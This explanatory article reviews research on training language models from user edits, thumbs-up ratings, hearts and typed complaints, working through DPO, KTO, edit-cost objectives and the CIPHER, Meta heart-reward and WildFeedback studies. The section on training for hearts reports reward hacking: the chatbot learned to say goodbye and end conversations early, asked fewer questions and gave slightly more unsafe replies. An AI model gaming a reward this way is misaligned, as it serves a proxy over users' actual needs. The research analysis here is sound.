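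Scientists edit in a similar way. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examined how they revised abstracts, some written by people and some by AI. They mainly substituted words and cut text. Even after these edits, the AI-written abstracts as a group remained statistically different from the human-written ones.

People may change little of an AI-written text even when it is supposed to state their own political views. In an experiment for *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom gave their views on political proposals in areas such as immigration and healthcare. An AI model turned their input into a paragraph, and the researchers asked them to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed the paragraph only 23% of the time. When they did, the typical edited version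 scored 0.96 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical.

Some participants were surely happy with the paragraph, while others may have thought it good enough or not worth the trouble of changing. A developer who learned only from edits would have learned nothing from 77% of cases, even though people's values plainly differ on the subject.

### How many corrections are about values

These studies describe five broad kinds of correction. Users correct facts, style, and how the model carried out the task, and they change responses to fit their personal taste or their values. No study counts all five in the same set of conversations, but two recent ones sorted complaints by cause.

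*MonitrLLM* (2026) reports failures in 45 of 194 conversations, which researchers read together with the users' own notes on how each had turned out. In 15 of these failures the model had misinterpreted the request, and in 10 the user kept trying without getting a usable result. Seven involved factual errors, and in 11 the user was dissatisfied for unclear reasons. The notes mattered because a response could look good in the transcript and still miss what the user was trying to do. Users also rated their satisfaction higher in the conversations with factual errors (3.57 on average) than in those with misinterpretations (2.80), though seven conversations are too few to support a firm conclusion.

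The other study, *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), covers 621 cases of dissatisfaction with AI models that work with audio. Of these, 56.7% involved the quality of the conversation, such as answering a simple question in so much detail that the user stopped listening. Failure to carry out the task was involved in 23.7% and misunderstood intent in 13.2%. A case could fall into several categories.

| Kind of correction | Example | Best available figure |
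|---|---|---|
| Facts | Replacing an invented source | 7 of 45 failures in *MonitrLLM* |
| Task | Repeating a request that the model misread | 25 of 45 failures in *MonitrLLM*, including those where repeated attempts got nowhere |
| Style | Asking for a shorter, plainer reply | 56.7% of cases in *Putting HUMANS first*, which also covers other conversational problems |
| Personal taste | Changing "cozy" to "comfortable" | None |
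| Values | Objecting to a sexist remark | None; probably a few per cent for general-purpose assistants |

The estimate in the last row comes from *MonitrLLM*. Its four main categories account for 43 of the 45 failures, assuming that each conversation has one label. That leaves two, or about 4%, for everything else, including complaints that a response was prejudiced, demeaning or morally wrong. The true share could be higher if some of the 11 users whose reasons were unclear had such an objection. It would be 29% if all of them did, but that seems unlikely. The sample is small and doesn't include companion apps, where people talk about love, identity and their own bodies and can be hurt by a remark about any of these.

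How many corrections concern values also depends heavily on what counts as a value. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) sorts problems in chatbot responses into 32 kinds of "value misalignment" under nine values. It counts a factual error as a failure of truthfulness, and forgetting what the user said as a failure of attentiveness. By that definition, nearly every correction is about values, so the term no longer distinguishes objecting to a sexist remark from objecting to a wrong date.

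Even with a narrower definition, it can be hard to tell what kind of correction a user has made. Suppose a user gets a pasta recipe and asks for a vegan version. The request is personal and shouldn't change the recipe for everyone, but the reason for it is unclear. The user might dislike meat, have a guest who doesn't eat it, or believe that killing animals is wrong. In a log of edits, a transgender user's correction of a pronoun would look much like the writer's swap of "cozy" for "comfortable", because each changes a single word.

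If only a few per cent of corrections concern values, a developer who trained on all corrections equally would mostly teach the model to read requests more carefully and write replies that are easier to use. Users would probably welcome that, but it would do little for a user whose AI companion keeps insulting them.

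## How an edit becomes training data

Suppose a trainee solicitor asks a writing assistant for an email to a client about moving a meeting. The 120-word draft begins "Hi Samuel,". She changes only the greeting, to "Dear Mr Okafor,", and sends the email. If the app keeps a record, the developer now has her request $x$, the draft $y$ and her edited version $y'$.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on a record like this. The model can learn to imitate the edited email, to prefer it to the draft, or to write drafts that need less editing, with the amount of editing as a penalty. Researchers usually study these kinds of feedback separately, but an edit supplies all three, and it comes from someone who needed the email and had a reason to get it right.

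### Imitating the edited email

The simplest option is supervised fine-tuning on the edited versions. With $n$ records, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

In other words, it makes each edited version more likely as a response to its request. The formula covers every word of the email, so the three words the trainee typed count no more than the words she kept from the model's draft. An email she sends unchanged is also a usable example, with $y' = y$.

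Imitation works badly when the edit is half-finished. Suppose the draft ended with "Cheers" and the trainee was too rushed to notice. Her version greets the client formally and signs off casually, and training on it makes the model more likely to produce that odd mixture. Collecting more records of the same kind would only make the model produce the mixture more reliably.

### Preferring the edited email to the draft

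Even a half-finished edit is usually an improvement, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only that. It treats $y'$ as the better response and $y$ as the worse one, and training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. Each fraction compares how likely a text is now with how likely it was at the start, and its logarithm is called the log-ratio.

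Words before the first change have no effect on this loss. Call the subject line $p$, the rest of the draft $s$ and the rest of the edited email $s'$. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each successive word, so

$$\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi(p\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(s'\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s'\mid x,p)}$$

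The log-ratio for the draft splits in the same way and has the same first term. Subtracting one log-ratio from the other removes that term, which leaves only the contribution of the text from the greeting onwards.

The words after the greeting are also the same in both emails, but they don't cancel exactly because the model predicts each word from everything before it. "Cheers" has one probability after "Dear Mr Okafor," and another after "Hi Samuel,". *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) gives a version of the loss that starts where the edit begins and compares only the replacement with the words it replaced. For the trainee's email, it would compare "Dear Mr Okafor," with "Hi Samuel,". The paper's own method imitates the corrected passage instead, and a systematic comparison of the two is left to future work.

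For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the model is identical to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are 0. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. If training then moves the log-ratio to +3 for the edited email and −5 for the draft, the edited email becomes about 20 times as likely as it was, and the draft about 150 times less likely. The number inside $\sigma$ is now $0.1 \times (3 - (-5)) = 0.8$, and the loss falls to 0.371.

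The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −2 and −10 would also give 0.371, even though the edited email would then be about seven times less likely than before training. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that something like this can happen in a simplified model that ignores word order. As DPO proceeds in that model, an upper limit on the probability of the preferred text keeps falling, and the probability moves to texts made up only of the words that most distinguish the preferred version from the other. For the trainee's email, such a text might repeat "Dear", "Mr" and "Okafor" over and over. Real language models are far more complicated, but Misra and colleagues found that their DPO-trained models also tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit.

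DPO provides no training signal from a draft that the user accepts unchanged. When $y' = y$, the two log-ratios are always equal, so the loss stays at 0.693 whatever the model does. To use those drafts, the developer has to train the model to imitate them or use a method such as KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which trains on single responses marked good or bad.

### Reducing the amount of editing

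The third option uses the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edited version. Counted in words, the trainee's edit has a distance of 3, because she changes "Hi" to "Dear" and "Samuel" to "Mr", and adds "Okafor". An accepted draft has a distance of 0.

The developer first trains a cost model $f$ to predict the distance from the request and the draft. Training then looks for the language model that minimises

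$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(x,y)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

This is the reward objective, except that it minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a score. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is the same. With enough records, the cost model could learn that users tend to edit client emails that begin with "Hi".

A cost model can be badly wrong about drafts unlike any in its records. In their theoretical work, Misra and colleagues therefore assign each draft the highest cost predicted by any model that fits the records well. They say this is impractical to compute in general, and they left cost training out of their experiments.

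A bigger problem is that edit distance measures how much text changed, not how much the change mattered morally or to the people involved. Replacing one slur has a distance of only 1. If the trainee deletes a 60-word paragraph because the email is too long, the distance is 60, which is 20 times that of the greeting. Dividing by the length of the draft, as Misra and colleagues do, gives 0.5 and 0.025, but the ratio between them is the same. Yet the client may not care about an extra paragraph and may be offended by a stranger using his first name.

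Edit distance is only loosely related to quality, too. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), 30 people rated how well AI-written summaries suited an assigned audience and then edited them. They tended to make smaller edits to summaries they rated higher, but the correlation was only −0.32.

### Edits that contain new information

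If the trainee's request mentioned only "Samuel", the model could not have known his surname. Training on her edit could then teach it to make up surnames for clients.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. In a private collection of 30,000 appointments, they estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one edit that the model's inputs didn't support. These edits could still be correct, because the doctor may have noticed something during the examination or heard it from a colleague.

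Because no real edits of this kind are public, Jeong and colleagues built a test set from the records of 5,821 hospital stays. Three small language models drafted a summary of each stay. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then simulated the edits by revising the drafts to match the summaries that clinicians had written, so the facts it added came from real clinicians.

Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its edited summaries. The new summaries matched the clinicians' more closely but were less faithful to the patients' records. For Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the three models, a measure of shared medical terms rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while an accuracy score on a five-point scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94. Undoing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented the loss of accuracy and kept much of the improvement.

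Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries of 10 hospital stays. For eight stays, they judged the original model's summary better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original for nine stays.

Jeong and colleagues treat all the changes made for one reason as a single edit. If a similar filter for emails did the same with the trainee's greeting and found no surname in her request, it would restore "Hi Samuel,". That would stop the model learning to invent surnames, but it would also discard the evidence that she wanted a formal greeting.

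They also tried removing edits that reflected a clinician's personal preferences. Here the language model that labelled the edits agreed with experts in only 13 of 25 cases, and the experts were unanimous in only 16. It would be just as hard to tell from one email whether "Dear Mr Okafor" is the trainee's own preference or her firm's custom.

### An assumption about how people edit

Misra and colleagues wanted to know when each way of training would work, so they needed a mathematical description of the user. They start from the model they would ideally like to reach:

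$$\pi_\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $c(x,y)$ is the average amount of editing that users would do to draft $y$. The ideal model is the starting model with its probabilities shifted towards drafts that users would edit little. It is ideal only in a narrow sense, because a false or unkind draft counts as good if users don't edit it.

They then assume that users edit towards this ideal in a particular way. If $q(y'\mid x,y)$ is the probability that a user shown $y$ turns it into $y'$, then

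$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose the ideal model is nine times as likely to open the email with "Dear Mr Okafor," as with "Hi Samuel,". If 45% of users shown the casual version make it formal, then 5% of users shown the formal version should make it casual.

This assumption implies that the probability of one version being preferred to another follows the same S-shaped formula as in a reward model, with less expected editing taking the place of a higher score. That gives Misra and colleagues a justification for using DPO even though the user wrote one of the two responses, whereas in ordinary preference training the model writes both.

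People probably don't edit this way, because deleting text is much easier than writing it. If the ideal model were equally likely to write an email with or without a certain 60-word paragraph, the equation would require users to add the paragraph as often as they cut it. To show that the assumption can hold, Misra and colleagues give an artificial example in which the user's choice of new text doesn't depend on the draft and every change takes the same effort.

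They also assume that, for any draft, the user has at least some minimum chance, $\gamma_{\min}$, of turning it into the best response in a single edit. This minimum is high for a thorough editor and low for one who fixes the greeting but overlooks "Cheers". Together, the two assumptions imply that a round of editing reduces the distance between the drafts and the ideal by at least a fraction $\gamma_{\min}$. If $\gamma_{\min}$ is 0.3, the distance shrinks by at least 30%.

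### What the theory says about each method

Under these assumptions, a model trained to imitate users' edits will have an error that more data can't remove. It learns to write text like what users had when they stopped editing, which may still fall short of the ideal. The error is small if users edit thoroughly or the starting model was already good.

The developer can reduce the error by repeating the process. After training on the first set of edits, the model begins its emails to clients with "Dear Mr Okafor,". The trainee no longer has to fix the greeting, so she notices "Cheers" and changes that instead. With $\gamma_{\min}$ at 0.3, five rounds would shrink the distance to about 17% of the original, ignoring errors from limited data. Misra and colleagues prove a guarantee for a procedure like this but don't test it.

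DPO has no such built-in error, but it may need a great many records. The number depends on how well the pairs cover the kinds of response a trained model might write. If users only changed greetings, the pairs would be little help in judging an email with an unusual ending.

Cost training doesn't require the assumption about how users edit. It needs less data when the cost follows a simple rule, and when the starting model writes good responses fairly often.

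All three results give an amount of data that would be enough. They don't prove that a method fails with less, so they can only suggest which method suits a particular case.

### Combining the methods

A developer who doesn't know how thoroughly users edit can combine methods. One way is to train a single model on imitation and preference together, with a weight that sets how much imitation counts. Misra and colleagues call this early ensembling.

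In late ensembling, the developer trains several models in different ways and chooses between them while people are using them. After trying each model once, the system picks the one with the lowest value of

$$\text{average edit cost so far} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where $t$ is the number of the current request, $N$ is how often the system has used that model and $\alpha$ sets how much it explores. The second term favours models it has rarely tried. Suppose one model has an average cost of 0.40 over ten emails and another has 0.45 over two. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, their values for the thirteenth email are about 0.35 and 0.34. The system picks the second model, because its higher average might just be bad luck.

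### Testing the methods on simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested these methods on summarising articles and writing emails. Qwen3 32B, a language model from Alibaba, simulated the user instead of real people taking part. It edited drafts to fit a hidden list of preferences that depended on the kind of document. One list asked for a structured, respectful email with a professional greeting and closing, much like what the trainee wanted.

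To produce the training data, the simulated user edited either as a "strong user", which applied every preference on the list, or as a "weak user", which applied only some of them each time to imitate half-finished edits. Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for each type of user, and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

They then tested each trained model on 200 new tasks, always with the strong user. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. A value can exceed 1 if the edited text is longer than the draft.

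| Method | Summaries, strong user in training | Summaries, weak user in training | Emails, strong user in training | Emails, weak user in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on edits | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Early ensembling | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |
| Late ensembling | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 |

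The results partly fit the theory. Supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced how much editing the summaries needed when the training edits were thorough, but hardly at all when they were partial. DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on both tasks when the edits were partial. However, when it learned to summarise from thorough edits, it did worse than no training, which the theory doesn't explain. Repeated text may have contributed, even though Misra and colleagues cut off every method's output once it began to repeat.

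Late ensembling was not the best method in any column. On emails with thorough training edits, it was slightly worse than each of the three models it was choosing between, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Its benefit was protection against choosing the wrong method. Misra and colleagues report that its largest shortfall from the best method was 0.159, against 0.161 for early ensembling, which is practically a tie. They seem to have found the largest shortfall in each of three runs and then averaged the results. Calculating the shortfalls from the table instead gives 0.084 and 0.150, a clearer advantage for late ensembling.

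The results were similar when Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, simulated the user in the test. Late ensembling again had the smallest shortfall without ever being the best method.

The trained models also mixed up the hidden preferences. The early ensemble wrote one summary as questions and answers when the listed preferences were emojis and foreshadowing, and another as ordinary prose when the listed preference was questions and answers. Similarly, a model trained on the trainee's edits could start addressing her friends by title and surname.

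### Describing the preference in words

The system can work out a written description of what the user wants and add it to the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. After the trainee's edit, the description might read "Greets clients formally, with title and surname." This doesn't require a separate model for every user, and users can read and correct their descriptions.

This approach comes from Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. They named the general framework PRELUDE and their own method CIPHER. For each new request, CIPHER does the following:

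1. It searches the user's history for the most similar earlier requests and retrieves the preferences it inferred from them.
2. If there are several, a language model combines them into one description.
3. The model writes a draft using the request and the description.
4. The user edits the draft or accepts it.
5. If the edits are substantial, the model writes a new description that explains them. If not, CIPHER keeps the description it has just used. It stores the result for similar requests in future.

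The search in step 1 is meant to keep a preference from being applied in the wrong situations. For example, it should retrieve the formal greeting for a new email to a client and something else for an email to a friend.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on the summary and email tasks that Misra and colleagues later adapted, with GPT-4 as both the assistant and the user. The best version of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by nearly a third on 200 summaries, from 48,269 tokens to 32,974, and by 73% on 200 emails, from 31,103 to 8,391. An assistant given the hidden preferences still needed much less editing, with totals of 6,573 tokens for the summaries and 1,851 for the emails.

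Matching preferences to situations was important. Gao and colleagues also tried two methods that inferred one preference for all kinds of documents. On summaries, both led to more editing than no learning, with totals of 57,915 and 65,218. Another method put similar past edits into the prompt without describing them. Its best total for summaries was 38,560, and it processed more than twice as much text as CIPHER.

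Less editing doesn't necessarily mean the system has understood the user. The version of CIPHER that led to the least email editing inferred a description closest to the correct hidden preference only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version got 49% right but led to more editing. *PREDICT* (2024) reports a correlation below 0.5 between the two measures and introduces a revised set of tasks.

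The hidden preferences may be part of the problem. According to *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), some hardly affect the text, either because they are vague ("skillful foreshadowing") or because models already write that way ("clear"). Others appear in several lists. For example, four of the five lists for summaries include a preference for short, brief or concise writing.

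Gao and colleagues ran small checks with people. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 73% of the pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on past edits. Three other people edited 20 summaries to fit the hidden preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with full knowledge of the preferences. But these editors were following preferences they had been given rather than their own.

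Gröner and Chiou compared simulated and real users more directly. Their methods were simpler than CIPHER and did not search for similar requests. One method showed the model the user's last five edits, and another kept a running list of inferred preferences. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods needed only one edit to beat an assistant that learned nothing, but they did not improve after that.

With real people, however, showing the model their past edits brought no significant improvement across ten summaries. The running list appeared to reduce editing, but all eight participants in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences, which Gröner and Chiou suspect was due to tiredness or lack of effort. They conclude that neither method was worth the extra computation. The evidence is limited because they kept only 30 of the 76 people they recruited, after some dropped out and others rushed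 or left the first summary unchanged.

A comparison of GPT-4o's edits with people's suggests why simulated users make learning look easier. When editing for young children, GPT-4o produced texts that averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. GPT-4o rewrote more thoroughly and consistently, so its preferences were easier to infer. Even when the system correctly noted that a person had shortened a summary, its later summaries didn't get shorter, because the note didn't include any lengths.

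### Training on marked passages

A system can also ask the user to point out the problem and let the model fix it. The trainee would highlight "Hi Samuel," and tick a reason such as "The tone or style doesn't fit what I expect." If the request didn't include a surname, the model might write "Dear Samuel,". That isn't quite what she wanted, but it is formal and doesn't require information the model lacks.

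CH-Wang and colleagues trained a model in this way, using passages that paid annotators had marked in answers about reviews, news stories, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote each answer one disliked passage at a time, from beginning to end. If the trainee marked the greeting, a long paragraph and "Cheers", the model would revise her draft email three times. Each revision forms a preference pair with the version before it, so the email would supply three pairs. The study's 277 answers supplied 1,303 pairs.

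CH-Wang and colleagues then trained the model on different kinds of pairs and had four people compare the results on 40 new prompts. They turned 263 of these comparisons into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a player with a higher score is expected to win more often.

| Training data | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 |
| Imitation of the fully rewritten answers | 1377 |
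| Pairs of separate answers, ranked by annotators | 1465 |
| The original answer and its first revision | 1525 |
| The original answer and its full rewrite | 1612 |
| Successive revisions, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 |
| All 1,303 pairs of successive revisions | 1634 |

The model trained on successive revisions scored 169 points higher than the one trained on ordinary ranked pairs, so people should prefer its answers about 73% of the time. This difference is only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 247 points. The small lead of successive revisions over full rewrites could easily be chance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing an answer with an improved version of itself, and it may matter little whether the model learns from every step.

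Training the model only to imitate fully rewritten answers did not improve it. The models trained on revisions all started from that model, and improved only when they also learned to prefer the better version of an answer. This suggests that the preference pair is the more useful part of a revision, though the model was small and imitated only 277 rewritten answers.

One weakness of successive revisions is that a half-revised answer may be inconsistent in style, as CH-Wang and colleagues note. After the first step, the trainee's email begins "Dear Mr Okafor," and still ends "Cheers". A reader might find that worse than the draft, which was casual throughout, yet training would mark it as better. CH-Wang and colleagues also found that DPO could fail catastrophically on pairs of successive revisions. For the models trained on revisions, they used a variant of DPO designed for pairs of very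 similar texts.

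## How ratings, flags and complaints become training data

A user who rewrites a reply gives the developer a better version to train on, but a user who presses thumbs down or reports it only judges that one reply, without providing another to imitate or compare it with. Developers can train on ratings and flags in two main ways. They can adjust the language model directly, making approved replies more likely and rejected ones less likely, or they can train a reward model to predict users' judgments and then use its scores. Complaints typed into the chat take more work, because a person or a program has to find them and then write the reply the user should have received.

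### Training on single labels

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a prompt, a response and a label of "desirable" or "undesirable". Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the method on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value uncertain gains and losses. According to that theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point, and a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size.

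KTO uses the same log-ratio as DPO, which compares how likely a response is now with how likely it was before training:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

As *SLIME* (2026) sets it out, the loss for one labelled response is

$$\ell(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta(r(x,y)-z_0))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r(x,y)-z_0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

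The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write good responses and less likely to write bad ones. The reference point $z_0$ is the average log-ratio of the model's own responses, so KTO compares the change in one response's likelihood with the average change across the model's output. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad labels count.

Suppose the comedian gives the mild parking joke a thumbs down and another joke a thumbs up. Before training, both log-ratios and $z_0$ are 0, so with both weights at 1 each joke has a loss of 0.5. Training then moves the rejected joke's log-ratio to −5, the approved joke's to +3 and $z_0$ to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.35 for the rejected joke and 0.45 for the approved one.

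The weights help when one label is much rarer than the other. If a developer has 1,000 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down, making the thumbs-down weight $\lambda_U$ ten times the thumbs-up weight $\lambda_D$ gives the two groups equal total weight.

The S-shaped curve also limits the influence of labels that contradict the rest. Its slope is 0.25 in the middle, where $r = z_0$, but only about 0.007 where $\beta(r-z_0)$ is 5. If most users have trained the model to strongly favour mild jokes, one more thumbs down on a mild joke will barely change it. This is useful when the label is accidental, but it also limits the influence of a comedian's considered objection.

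Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO mostly by splitting each preference pair into two examples, one labelled desirable and the other undesirable. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and it matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. Even a simpler method, which gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected response −1, did as well as DPO on all but the largest model. So a developer may lose little by not knowing which two responses a person compared. However, these labels came from people who had compared two responses, whereas thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come only from users who choose to give them.

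A developer can also treat a report as an undesirable label. KTO then makes the reported response less likely, but the label doesn't determine what the model writes instead. A companion chatbot trained not to make one sexist remark might make a different one. The formula also doesn't include the reason the user ticked, so "offensive" and "out of date" count equally unless the developer gives them different weights.

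### Predicting hearts at Meta

Meta trained a reward model on its users' reactions. To choose which reaction to use, Han and colleagues looked at whether new users of Meta AI were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, allowing for how much those users had done on that day. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. They chose hearts partly because of this link with continued use.

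Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in their training set of one million examples. A random sample would need about 100 million messages to contain that many hearts. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict whether a reply would get a heart.

Because hearts are a hundred times more common in the training set than in the app, the model's raw score overstates the real chance of a heart. Call the raw score $s$ and the real chance $p$. If Meta sampled the replies with hearts at random, and likewise the replies without them, the correction is

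$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{0.001/0.999}{0.1/0.9}$$

The last fraction is the odds of a heart in the app divided by the odds in the training set, or about 0.009. A raw score of 0.5 has odds of 1, so the real odds are 0.009 and the real chance of a heart is about 0.9%, roughly nine times the average. The correction never changes which of two replies scores higher, so a system that only has to pick the better one doesn't need it.

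Han and colleagues also worried that a reward model might learn less from labels on unconnected conversations than from preference pairs. When a user gives a heart after ten turns, the cause may be the last reply, an earlier one or the user's good mood. To check, they took a public set of preference pairs and kept only one response from each, with its label. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on whole pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. But annotators had made every label by comparing two responses, so the test didn't include the ambiguity of real hearts.

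The heart model predicted hearts well, scoring a reply that had received a heart above one that had not about 85% of the time. It was even better at comparing whole chatbots. Han and colleagues took ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them trained to get hearts, and calculated each version's average score on the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tried the versions on real users.

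But the heart model was poor at telling true replies from false ones. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Han and colleagues tried to filter these refusals out of the training set, but this had little effect, so they left the refusals in and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

### What training for hearts did

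Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses, a reward model scored them, and training moved the model towards the best one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Training combined rewards for helpfulness, weighted at 0.7, and safety, weighted at 0.3, both based on expert annotators' judgements, with a reward for hearts weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.

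Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Average helpfulness score | Unsafe responses in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, the increases are small. Per million messages, the version without the heart reward would get about 1,000 hearts, the version with the lower weight 1,097, and the version with the higher weight 1,280. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 19% for the smaller increase and 19% to 37% for the larger. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user may send dozens of prompts and hearts.

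The drop in helpfulness is harder to interpret, since a reward score has no natural zero. If the scores are on the usual scale for preference pairs, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts to the version with the higher weight on hearts about 56% of the time. Both versions trained for hearts also gave slightly more unsafe responses, so the safety reward did not fully offset the lower scores that the heart model gives refusals.

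Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The model also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because many users give one as they leave. In one conversation, the version with the lower weight on hearts answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the higher weight said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that reward.

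This is reward hacking, because the model raised the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Warm farewells had been correlated with satisfying conversations, and the model learned to produce the farewells. Meta had chosen hearts because they correlated with people coming back, but the training taught the model to end conversations early. Han and colleagues limited the problem by lowering the weight on hearts. They suggest it would be better to reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a goodbye in the middle of a conversation would get no reward.

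### From a complaint to a training example

Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe, the reply leaves out the baking powder, and she types "you forgot the baking powder". A developer can turn her message into training data in four steps:

1. A language model reads the conversation and picks out her message as a complaint.
2. A model decides whether acting on the complaint would help anyone who asked the same question. Adding baking powder would, but making the recipe vegan would not.
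3. A model rewrites the recipe with her complaint as guidance.
4. The developer trains on the new recipe, either alone or as the better half of a preference pair with the old one. The complaint itself is left out, so that the model learns to include the baking powder without being told.

Each step can go wrong. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this process on 148,715 conversations from WildChat. They had GPT-4o look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision. It found at least one sign in about 13% of the conversations. People who checked its labels agreed with it moderately well, about as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.

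Keeping only the complaints that apply to everyone removes about half the data. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash filtered complaints from a collection of public chats this way and kept 47.9% of them. A human annotator reviewed 165 of its decisions and found 86.1% right and 7.3% wrong, but didn't know the subject well enough to judge the rest.

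For this step, Gemini was instructed to keep complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing information, and to discard purely subjective ones, such as "I don't like your tone". This rule would exclude the comedian's "meaner, please" and most complaints that rest on a local norm. It is sensible if the aim is to improve one model for everybody, but a developer who used only the remaining complaints would learn almost nothing about the standards on which communities differ.

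Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise what each user seemed to want, for example concise and direct answers. GPT-4o then wrote a new reply with that summary in its instructions. The instructions also required the reply to be safe, because some users wanted explicit or otherwise harmful content. The researchers paired each new reply, as the preferred one, with the reply the user had complained about, which gave them 20,281 preference pairs.

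Shi and colleagues also made versions in which a smaller model wrote both replies in each pair, one with the summary and one without. The smaller models were worse at following the summaries. In a sample of 500 pairs, over 70% of GPT-4o's new replies fitted the user's wishes better than the alternative did, compared with about half of the smaller models' replies. The researchers discarded the smaller models' failed pairs before training.

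### Training on complaints

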